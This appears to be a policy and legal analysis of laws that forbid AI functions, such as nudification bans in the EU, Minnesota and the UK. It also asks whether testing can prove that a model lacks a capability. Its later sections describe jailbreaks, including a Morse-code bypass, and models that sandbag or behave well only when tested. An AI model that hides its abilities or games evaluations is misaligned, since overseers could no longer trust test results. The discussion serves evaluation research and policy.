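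If a user got around the filter, that would not by itself prove a breach. The regulator would consider how the filter compared with those of similar services, how often it failed in testing and whether the company should have anticipated the method. The company's response would also matter, because the safeguards must correct misuse as well as prevent it. For providers that keep control of their systems, recital 12 suggests tracking and reporting methods of misuse, within the limits of privacy law. An inspector can check the duty to correct misuse quite precisely, using the date of a complaint, the date of the fix and a test of whether the old method still works. A company that left a reported loophole open for months would be in a weak position even if its filter scored very well on average.

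The company may block every realistic nude to avoid judging consent and to reduce its risk of a fine. Seck and Maier warn that providers will struggle to prevent prohibited images without also blocking lawful ones. The regulation allows medical simulations and consensual images, but the new paragraphs do not require a general-purpose editor to offer them.

The developer of an **open-weight image model** may have trained it to refuse or cleaned its training data, but cannot monitor users or repair every copy once people have downloaded it. Recital 12 allows for this by making the duty to correct misuse depend on what is reasonable for the system, given factors that include its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". The developer might have to fix the next version and warn users, but could hardly be required to retrieve copies from strangers' computers.

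Open releases are not exempt, because the Act's open-source exclusion does not cover prohibited practices, as Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* confirms. But as with the original prohibitions, a developer that published only weights could argue that it had not supplied a system. That argument would be much weaker if the download included an interface or the developer offered a public demo online.

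Some online tools on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and demonstrations, would clearly have had trouble complying with the ban if it had applied earlier. In July 2026 a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools there would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and that only 3% had any moderation, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. A plain prompt involves no technical modification, so the output was easy to obtain in the sense that paragraph 1a requires. It would be harder to decide whether each tool's legal provider was the website, the developer of the model or the person who had put the two together.

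The ban applies more naturally to someone who strips the safeguards from an open model and distributes the result than to the original developer. Köver reports that the new rules treat a deliberately modified system as a separate development for which the modifier is liable. This is not explicit in Paragraph 1a, but it follows at least in part from the condition that the forbidden output must be available without significant technical modification. That condition protects the original developer if the change was significant. The regulation does not define "significant", and it is unclear whether cheap retraining would qualify.

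### How far the final text answers its critics

In April 2026, while lawmakers were still negotiating, the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch published *Addition to the AI Act*, a position paper on liability. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported a ban but argued that nobody can guarantee users will never get round a safeguard. They wanted to punish only companies that had failed to install adequate safeguards, and they opposed banning systems whose safeguards users could bypass "only with considerable effort". They also feared that liability for every misuse would harm open-source development.

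The final text largely follows this argument but sets a slightly different threshold, because "considerable effort" and "significant technical modification" are different measures. A user might spend days rewording requests until one succeeds, which takes considerable effort but changes nothing in the system. Under recital 12, the provider still has to account for such a jailbreak if it is reasonably foreseeable. Another user might remove a safeguard from an open model in minutes with software someone else wrote. That takes little effort, but a court might still regard the change as technically significant.

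Seck and Maier approved of both proposals sparing companies with effective safeguards, because no safeguard works perfectly. But they objected that the proposals did not explain what would be sufficient, so each provider could interpret "effectiveness" in its own way. They asked lawmakers to make providers explain in detail how their safeguards worked and how effective they expected them to be, so that independent technologists could test the claims.

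Lawmakers answered only part of this objection. Recital 12 now explains what "adequate" means, and its references to the state of the art and to demonstrable results would make it hard for a provider to rely on its own opinion. But the new paragraphs of Article 5 do not require providers to publish an explanation or a predicted failure rate, and they give outside researchers no right to test anything. A company with excellent evidence that its filter works could therefore show it only to a regulator that asked.

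AlgorithmWatch wanted image-editing apps and general-purpose AI to obtain permission from every real person they depicted, except in art and satire. The final text is much narrower and calls for consent mechanisms only in systems intended for intimate material, so an ordinary photo editor doesn't need permission from everyone in a holiday picture. The narrower scope also limits a danger Seck and Maier had raised, that identity and consent checks can threaten people's privacy, particularly that of sex workers and other vulnerable people.

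### Draft guidelines and fines

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the two new prohibitions the day those bans began to apply. The draft explains how the bans work and complements the 2025 guidelines on the original prohibitions, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The public can comment until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore had to comply before the Commission had settled its interpretation, and its reading of "adequate" may still change.

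National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. Before the ban took effect, Lithuania's communications regulator told Tech Policy Press that practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined at the EU level" (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*). On 2 December, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps, which users find through their services.

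The maximum fine is the same as for the rest of Article 5, the higher of €35 million and 7% of annual turnover. But Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit for small and medium-sized businesses is the lower of the two. A nudification business with an annual turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, even if forbidden images were its entire product.

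## How have other legislatures and courts defined a forbidden function?

The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images requires a regulator to judge whether a provider's safeguards were good enough. Other legislatures require enforcers to prove different things. Minnesota's law depends mainly on what a service lets its users make, two British offences on what a tool is for, and a Texas law on what the developer intended. California nearly adopted a test of what a chatbot could foreseeably do. The choice of test determines how much an enforcer has to know about a model and whether the law covers general-purpose models.

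### Minnesota: what a service lets its users make

Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, the first in any US state, took effect on 1 August 2026. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify an image or video. They also must not nudify an image on a user's behalf, and nobody may advertise a service that does either.

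To "nudify" means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part that an original image of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to the identifiable person.

The statute does not mention intent or consent, and it gives no defence to a provider with good safeguards. In a typical case, the enforcer would need the original photograph, the altered one and evidence of which service produced it. Nobody would have to inspect the model's weights or measure how often its filter fails.

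Minnesota's penalty is at most $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, though news reports often omit that this is a maximum. Victims can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. A popular image editor that lets through 1,000 forbidden images a month might still comply with EU law if its filter stops nearly all such requests. If Minnesota users made all 1,000, the provider could face penalties of up to $500 million for that month.

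The provider's best argument might depend on the word "allow", which the statute does not define. A company that prohibits nudification, filters requests and bans offenders could argue that it did not allow nudification by the one user who got past its filter. But the legislature did not include a defence for reasonable precautions, so a court might well reject this argument.

The words "access" and "download" also suggest that a violation can occur before anyone makes an image. If a user downloads an undressing app and never opens it, the state would have to show what the app can do, which would take a few minutes if the app has no filters.

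Minnesota's law exempts services that require "technical skill" from the user, which it defines as a "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" in controlling the output. Conventional photo-editing software is the clearest example. The EU's test depends on whether the user had to modify the system significantly, whereas Minnesota's depends on how much the user contributed to the picture. This difference matters for open-weight models. Someone might spend an afternoon installing an image model that can then produce a fake nude of anyone with one click. The exemption probably would not apply, because the user's skill went into the installation rather than the picture. It is less clear whether a developer that only published the weights still "owns or controls" the program that the user runs.

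### xAI's challenge

xAI, the company behind Grok, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026 and asked for an injunction two days later, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because it restricts speech by its content and is overbroad. Under the overbreadth doctrine, a court can strike down a law if its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

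xAI accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in preventing people from spreading fake nudes of others without their consent. Its complaint is about everything else the law covers. It objects that the definition of "intimate part" includes body parts that people routinely show in public, as Fortune (2026) reports. It also objects that the law makes no exception for consensual images or for political, artistic, medical and journalistic ones, and that it makes companies liable even if they prohibit nudification and enforce the prohibition. xAI argues that existing laws, such as Minnesota's deepfake statute and the federal Take It Down Act, are less restrictive ways to deal with the harm.

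In the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state replies that the law regulates conduct, "whether a technical tool can have a certain feature", and not the content of anyone's speech. It argues that adults who want a nude picture of themselves can take one, that a satirist who wants a shirtless politician can use Photoshop, and that the realism requirement already excludes parody. On the alternatives, the state argues that laws against sharing images apply only after someone has made them, and that more than half of victims do not know who did it.

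The argument about features depends on a company being able to switch off nudification separately. The memorandum relies on a declaration from xAI's side to say that the company "admits it can selectively disable" the feature, but it also describes that feature as image editing. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that xAI said it would suspend features for Minnesota users out of concern about fines. Turning off a product feature in one state is a form of blocking and leaves the model unchanged. An inspector in Minnesota can easily verify it by checking whether the feature works there. But if the only reliable way to comply is to disable editing of all photographs of people, the law restricts far more lawful expression than the state suggests by calling the block "targeted".

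The state also answers the complaint about strict liability with xAI's own figures. In 2026 the company had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent over 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. In its memorandum, the state infers that xAI knows how to identify unlawful uses and has failed to stop them. The figures show that xAI can detect a great deal of misuse, but they are weaker evidence that it could have prevented that misuse, because a company might suspend an account only after the user has obtained an image.

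xAI told the appeals court that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people. When a local television station tried several products in August, some still made explicit images but Grok rejected the attempt, according to FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*. One refusal says little about how the filter performs against determined users. Under Minnesota's law, though, one success could be enough to establish a violation.

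Judge Donovan Frank refused the injunction on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and, as AI Challenge Watch notes, did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on them. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction while its appeal proceeds. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

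The appeals court's order therefore gives no guidance on how a state may define a forbidden function. It is also unclear whether the order blocks the law for everyone or only for xAI. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the law as on hold, but xAI asked the court only to bar enforcement against xAI. In earlier cases, Fortune notes, a court blocked California's law on election deepfakes on free-speech grounds, while Minnesota's had so far survived.

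Minnesota's ban is easy to enforce because an enforcer doesn't have to prove intent or lack of consent and needs little evidence beyond the pictures. xAI challenges the absence of these requirements, which also means that the law covers pictures that harm nobody. If the legislature added exceptions to satisfy a court, the state would have more to prove in every case.

### Britain: what a tool is for

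UK ministers chose to target the people who make and supply nudification tools. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The offence came into force in England and Wales on 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison.

The word "purported" describes the images, not the tool. *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, part of a 2025 act, defines a purported intimate image as one that appears to be a photograph or film of a person but is not, or is not only, a real one. The offence can therefore apply even if the tool does not claim to be a nudifier. It applies if a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would consider that the defendant made or supplied the tool for use as a nudifier.

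The seller's claims are still likely to be the best evidence. As under the EU's intended-purpose test, an app's name and advertisements could prove the case without measuring its abilities. An app could count as a tool for making such images even if its results were clumsy, while a far more capable image editor might not. Because the standard is a reasonable person's view, a seller cannot escape the prohibition by adding a disclaimer, as it might hope to under a test that relied only on its own documents.

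The offence covers more kinds of tool than Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which applies only to systems. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to include a file of weights. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) lists AI models among the tools the offence will capture, along with apps, websites and bots. The two ministers add that the offence applies whether people use the tool for consensual or non-consensual images.

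A general-purpose image model would still fall outside the offence unless a reasonable person thought that someone had made or supplied it for this use. Most people would probably not think that of an ordinary photo editor, even if a few users had misused it. A product with a mode for sexual content, or one whose owner kept selling it unchanged after users had made thousands of such images, would be a closer case. The model's ability would then be one of several circumstances to consider.

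The defendant has a defence if it can "prove that they took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent. The quality of the safeguards matters, much as it does in the EU, but here the defendant bears the burden of proof. The prosecution can prove its case from the sales page, and the company then has to produce evidence about its filters. A general-purpose provider near the boundary would therefore have a strong reason to keep test results. The section does not define "all reasonable steps". In October the Home Office published non-statutory guidance for police on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

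The Act is more lenient towards websites that host other people's tools. An internet service that stores a nudification tool for a user commits no offence if it did not know what the tool was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A prosecutor pursuing a model-hosting site would therefore have to address what the site knew about a particular upload.

A second offence covers generators of child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a thing for creating such images, or to possess or supply a thing "made or adapted for use" in this way. The maximum sentence is five years. In late August 2026, the official text of the Act's part on *Sexual offences and offenders* still marked the section as not in force. The section has no defence of reasonable steps, but people charged with possessing or supplying a generator have a defence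 if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.

Whether a tool has been "adapted" depends on its history. If someone fine-tunes an open-weight image model on abuse images, the training files, the scripts and the person's messages could all show the purpose of the adaptation. The original model may have been able to produce similar images, but its developer did not make it for that purpose, so merely having a copy would not count as possessing an illegal generator.

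The weakness of such a test is that it depends on records of how and why someone changed the model. If investigators find only an unlabelled file of weights, they may have to run it to learn what it does, and its output may not reveal why anyone made it. Someone could fine-tune a model on lawful adult pornography and end up with one that also depicts children. A prosecutor would then have to show that the person had adapted the model for this use and that it was not a side effect.

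### Texas: what the developer intended

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, adopted in 2025 and effective in January 2026, goes furthest in using purpose to define what it forbids. It prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. It also prohibits developing or deploying a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes.

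Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the company 60 days to correct a violation. The attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data and safeguards. The most useful evidence for proving a case would be internal messages, design documents and marketing. Testing the model would seldom reveal what its developer intended, although a system that did nothing but digitally undress people would be strong evidence of that intent.

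The words "sole intent" largely exclude general-purpose models from the deepfake provision. A company that builds a model to edit photographs, draw diagrams and make advertisements has many intentions, so the provision would not apply even if the company knew that some customers would misuse the model. If a court judged intent by the whole system, the provision might not apply even to a company that deliberately added an undressing feature to a broader product. The self-harm provision is worded more loosely and could cover a single behaviour deliberately built into a general-purpose chatbot, but it would not cover a chatbot that encouraged self-harm because of a flaw in its training.

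### California: what a chatbot could foreseeably do

California's AB 1064 would have regulated companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship with the user. An operator could not have offered one to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. This included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, offering therapy without professional supervision, and engaging in sexually explicit conversation.

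The bill came closer than any of the other laws here to banning an ability. It would have applied whatever the developer intended, and even if no child had received a harmful message. An enforcer could have tried to prove a breach with a single conversation that an ordinary child might plausibly have had. The operator would have had the much harder task of ruling out such conversations in advance. Almost any capable language model can write an explicit story or encourage self-harm if someone gets past its safeguards, so the bill's reach would have depended heavily on how "foreseeably" was interpreted. Few chatbots could have complied if the word covered well-known jailbreaks, but one with good filters might have if it covered only ordinary use by children.

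Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, warning that its broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using such products entirely. He signed a milder law, SB 243, which requires operators to maintain protocols against content about suicide and to take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from users they know are minors. An inspector can check whether a protocol exists and whether the company follows it, without having to prove anything about all the chatbot's possible outputs.

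Newsom objected that operators who could not meet the condition would withdraw from the market, which would also take chatbots away from children who used them harmlessly. His veto shows that a test of foreseeable ability is politically difficult to enact for a general-purpose product, though not that the test is unworkable.

### Illinois: what a company offers

Illinois's 2025 law on AI therapy, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, takes the much older approach of regulating a profession. Nobody may provide, advertise or otherwise offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. The state's professional regulator can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

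A company that sells an "AI therapist" is easy to prosecute because its advertisement is strong evidence of what it offers. What a product claims to be can also affect whether it is lawful, because the Act excludes self-help material that does not purport to be therapy. A general-purpose assistant that comforts a grieving user probably falls outside the ban if its provider has never offered it as a therapist. But the Act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, and it covers providing therapy as well as advertising it. A regulator could therefore argue that an assistant that regularly conducted something like therapy was providing it, whatever its marketing said, but would need evidence from conversations to show this.

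The Act also restricts therapists. They may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. Like the EU's ban on emotion inference at work, the ban on detecting emotions restricts use in a particular setting rather than the model's underlying ability, so checking compliance would depend more on the therapist's records than on the model.

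### The tests compared

The same general-purpose model could pass one of these tests and fail another. If a chatbot encouraged a 14-year-old to hurt herself, Texas would have to show that a developer had intended that result. California's bill would have required proof only that such a conversation was foreseeable, if the product counted as a companion chatbot. Illinois would need evidence that someone had offered or provided therapy.

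| Test | Example | What an enforcer has to prove | Does it reach a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Texas | The developer or distributor aimed at the forbidden result; for sexual deepfakes, that this was its sole aim | Hardly ever where the aim must be the only one; otherwise only for deliberate behaviour |
| Design or adaptation | UK offence on child abuse image generators | Someone made or adapted the tool for the forbidden use | Not the original model, but a version that someone has retrained for that use |
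| Claim or apparent purpose | England and Wales on intimate image generators; Illinois on therapy | Advertisements, instructions or other circumstances show what the tool or service is for | Usually only if someone markets or supplies it for that use, though Illinois also covers providing therapy |
| Foreseeable ability | California's vetoed AB 1064 | The product could behave in the forbidden way in foreseeable circumstances | Yes, if the product counts as a companion chatbot |
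| Actual output | Minnesota, when a user has made an image | The service produced a realistic intimate image of an identifiable person | Yes, whatever its purpose, unless making the image required the user's technical skill |

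## Can testing prove that a model lacks a function?

A single forbidden output proves that a product can produce it. Minnesota could rely on one nudified picture, and California's vetoed bill would have let an enforcer rely on one conversation. A provider that wants to prove its product can't produce such output can only point to tests in which it didn't, and the value of those tests depends on how the testers chose them and how hard they tried to elicit the output.

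### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester picks n requests at random from those that customers send, tries them on the product and gets no forbidden output. If the product's true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent requests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the tester rules out any p that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

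With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%. A service that handles a million requests a day could produce 300 forbidden outputs daily and still have a one-in-20 chance of passing all 10,000 tests. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one forbidden output a day would take about three million clean tests.

Public test suites are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight suites for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a test with no failures puts an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate. A model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts would pass all 313 prompts in another suite, StrongREJECT, 73% of the time.

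The suites are much better at detecting common failures. If a model gets through 299 prompts without a failure, an inspector can rule out a failure rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. An inspector needs very few tests to catch an app that undresses people in photos whenever a user asks, but thousands to show that a well-filtered image editor fails less than once in 1,000 requests.

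The 3/n formula also assumes the tests are independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one request are closer to one independent test than to 10,000. Repeating the same prompt can still be informative, because a model's output is partly random and it may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found some failures in every configuration it sampled, even with the prompt and settings fixed. Estimated failure rates started near zero and levelled off only after a moderate number of repetitions, so a tester who tried each prompt once would have underestimated the failure rate.

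Published results often give no usable value for n. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected zero or near-zero results from several developers. An OpenAI result counted repeated attempts at one task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while Google's Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the difficulty. An inspector can't simply put any of these counts into the formula. A "0%" reported without a count might also be a small number rounded down.

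A law could accept statistical evidence if it specified how much doubt it would tolerate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying that a system's failure rate is below a chosen threshold. The true rate could still be higher, and the paper notes that legal frameworks have to allow for this. The proposal uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is much more cautious than the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the standard form of the inequality gives an upper bound of about 1.2%, compared with 0.03% from the rule of three. A regulator using it might therefore refuse to certify a product that was safe enough. The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images sets neither a threshold nor a level of confidence.

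### People who search for failures

The 3/n bound applies only to the mix of requests from which the tester sampled. Someone who wants a forbidden output adjusts their requests based on the product's responses, rather than picking them at random, and shares whatever works. An attacker needs only one prompt that works every time, and such a prompt can exist even if the average failure rate across all requests is tiny.

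The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda, describes an AI system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release. If a tester had sampled 10,000 ordinary requests, probably none would have been in Morse code. The resulting bound would have been correct for ordinary requests but would not have covered users who knew to ask in Morse code.

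Testers can't try every prompt. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has around 100,000 of them. With a vocabulary of that size, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible prompts that are 100 tokens long. A tester who ran a million prompts a second for a billion years would cover about 3 × 10²² of them. Nearly all of the 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts are gibberish, so an attacker would want to search far fewer. But even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain.

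A better approach is to search as an attacker would, using skilled people or another model that invents attacks and learns from the replies. A clean result means that a particular team with a particular budget found nothing. That can be good evidence, but it does not give a failure rate, because the team did not choose its attacks at random.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that a clean test record limits the risk from a sustained campaign only if the tester also models how much failed attempts hinder the attacker. If a service closes an account after a few suspicious requests, an attacker may give up long before finding a prompt that works. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can fail a million times with almost no penalty, so the same clean record is far less reassuring.

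### Forecasting failures that no test has found

Testers can learn more from failed attempts by estimating how likely each prompt was to succeed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a prompt produces the forbidden output the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that fails in one test might still succeed one time in 10,000. A tester can estimate this probability by generating many answers to the same prompt or, when looking for one specific sentence, by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the words in that sentence.

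Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. These probabilities rise fairly regularly as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the best of 100 prompts elicits a forbidden output once in 10⁶ attempts, and the best of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 100,000 prompts will work about once in 60 attempts, even though the tester may never have seen a forbidden output. The researchers assume that −log(−log p), where p is the highest elicitation probability, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit that line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it.

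To check the method, researchers had a version of Claude without refusal training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions on making it. They made forecasts from small subsets of the prompts and compared them with the results from much larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, forecasts for the most effective prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they would falsely reassure a developer.

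Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment that generated whole answers also produced fairly accurate forecasts. The researchers also found that the total risk could be high even if no single prompt worked reliably, because many small chances add up.

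This kind of forecast could help a regulator estimate how many forbidden images a popular editor will produce in a month, which is relevant to whether its safeguards "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images under EU law. But the method assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, so a forecast based on plain English requests would not have predicted the Morse code trick. Jones and colleagues also did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts.

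### Refusals and ability

A model's refusal to do a task is not evidence that it would have failed at it. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Someone who took refusals as a sign of inability might conclude that Astra was worse at hacking than Sol.

Astra is in fact much better at hacking than Sol. The security company Irregular gave both models 226 hacking challenges built on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Fortune (2026) reports that, during one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

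Ability and refusal are also distinct in other companies' models. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics. It used multiple-choice questions to measure what each model knew, and also measured how well the product resisted an automated attacker over several turns and how usable its answers were when it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted. The products that resisted best did not give less usable answers when they complied, so a high refusal rate was a poor guide to the harm from each failure.

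The same experiments show how easily a tester can misinterpret a missing reply. In the most extreme case, the service silently dropped 78.6% of requests before the tester saw any reply. Counting these as refusals by the model would wrongly attribute the effect of an external filter to the model's training, and counting them as evidence that the model lacks the ability would be a worse mistake. Jin and colleagues used an AI judge that scored answers roughly 20 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale, so they treat their results as rankings, not absolute measures of risk.

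A tester who wants to know what a model can do therefore has to switch off the filters and use a version that does not refuse. Testing the ordinary product is enough for a law like Minnesota's, which depends on what customers can get.

### The UK's tests of two Astra models

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an unusually clear test of ability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated computer network built for practising break-ins. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, which contained a weak path for the models to find, Zero Energy had stronger defences and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that the UK's National Cyber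 Security Centre reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The models had no human help, but nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the cybersecurity safeguards. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. The tests show that the models have the ability, but not that an ordinary customer can use it.

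One unaided break-in proves that a model can sometimes do it, but a run of failures doesn't prove that it can't. At the usual 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. Twelve failures in 12 runs would still leave open a success rate of up to 22%, which would be enough for an attacker who could afford to repeat a $168 run.

Sol's failures were evidence about Sol, at least with the methods AISI used, but did not show what its successors would do. If a regulator had certified "OpenAI's model" as unable to break into such a network, the certificate would have been wrong as soon as the company replaced Sol with Astra. A finding of inability has to name an exact version of the weights, and the provider needs a new finding for each new version.

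### Drawing out what a model can do

Switching off the safeguards is only the first part of elicitation, a tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do. A badly worded prompt can make a capable model look incompetent. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) consider it difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, because there may always be a better prompt that nobody has found.

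Researchers tested whether fine-tuning could reveal abilities that ordinary prompting missed. Nobody can be sure how much ability is hidden in a normal model, so they built models in which they had hidden it themselves. They trained a capable model to give strong answers when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. One version wrote good computer code with the password, but without it wrote code like that of a model with a seventh as many parameters. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the models without using the password.

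Fine-tuning on a single good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked others as well, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

The method was much less reliable when the examples were poor. Training on a weaker model's answers left performance well below what the password unlocked, however many examples the researchers used. They noted that this made some real evaluations less convincing, including Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on examples from an earlier Claude. A tester looking for an ability beyond any available expert or model faces the same problem, because nobody can supply good examples.

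The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no worked examples because the model attempts many problems and is rewarded for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one. In that case, the model almost never reached a correct answer, so there was little to reward. A low score after this kind of training could therefore mean either that the ability was missing or that the training failed to recover it.

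These experiments are old and used small models. Greenblatt and colleagues also warned that naturally hidden abilities might be harder to bring out than the ones they put behind a password. In a toy experiment, models that had been locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. The researchers did not consider developers who try to make fine-tuning fail, as a company hiding something from an inspector might.

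Retraining creates the opposite problem too, because a tester may teach the model a function it did not have. A model that can write working exploits after retraining on ten examples could almost certainly do most of the work already, but one that needs ten million examples probably learned the skill from them. There is no sharp boundary between these cases, so a claim that a function is absent needs to state how much retraining it covers.

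### Sandbagging and test awareness

Poor performance may also be sandbagging, which means performing below true ability on a test. A company could train a model to sandbag, a possibility Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions. A model might also learn to do it without anyone intending it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) reports that researchers have trained and prompted models to hide chosen abilities during evaluations, and that recent models are increasingly aware of when someone is testing them. Researchers have proposed countermeasures, but Schulz noted that nobody had yet validated them in experiments.

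Most models that fail a difficult task are probably just bad at it. But an inspector who sees only the score can't distinguish inability from sandbagging, and the provider may have a strong financial interest in a low score. High scores are much less doubtful, because a model can't fake breaking into a well-defended network.

Test awareness can also distort tests of the finished product. A model that recognises a test might refuse more often than it would for a customer, making its safeguards look better than they are. The European Commission has described this problem as a possible breach of the AI Act, giving the example of a deceptive system that behaves well only during evaluation. Testers can make their requests resemble real ones or compare test results with records of actual use, but neither method guarantees that the model behaves the same way in both settings.

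### The inability argument

Developers have often combined such tests into a broader case that a model is safe to release. Schulz calls this an inability safety case: a structured argument that a system lacks the capabilities to cause a catastrophe in any plausible deployment. The same reasoning could support a claim that a model lacks a function that a law forbids. Suppose a provider wants to show that its model cannot break into a defended company network. The argument has four steps:

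1. The provider defines the threat, including who would use the model, what equipment and knowledge they would have, and what would count as success.
2. It chooses proxy tasks that are safer or easier to test than a real attack. Any model capable of the attack should be able to do them.
3. Testers try to elicit the model's best performance on these tasks, with at least as much skill and money as the attacker would have.
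4. If the model still fails, the provider checks whether it falls short by a wide enough margin to allow for better elicitation and for any improvements before the next test.

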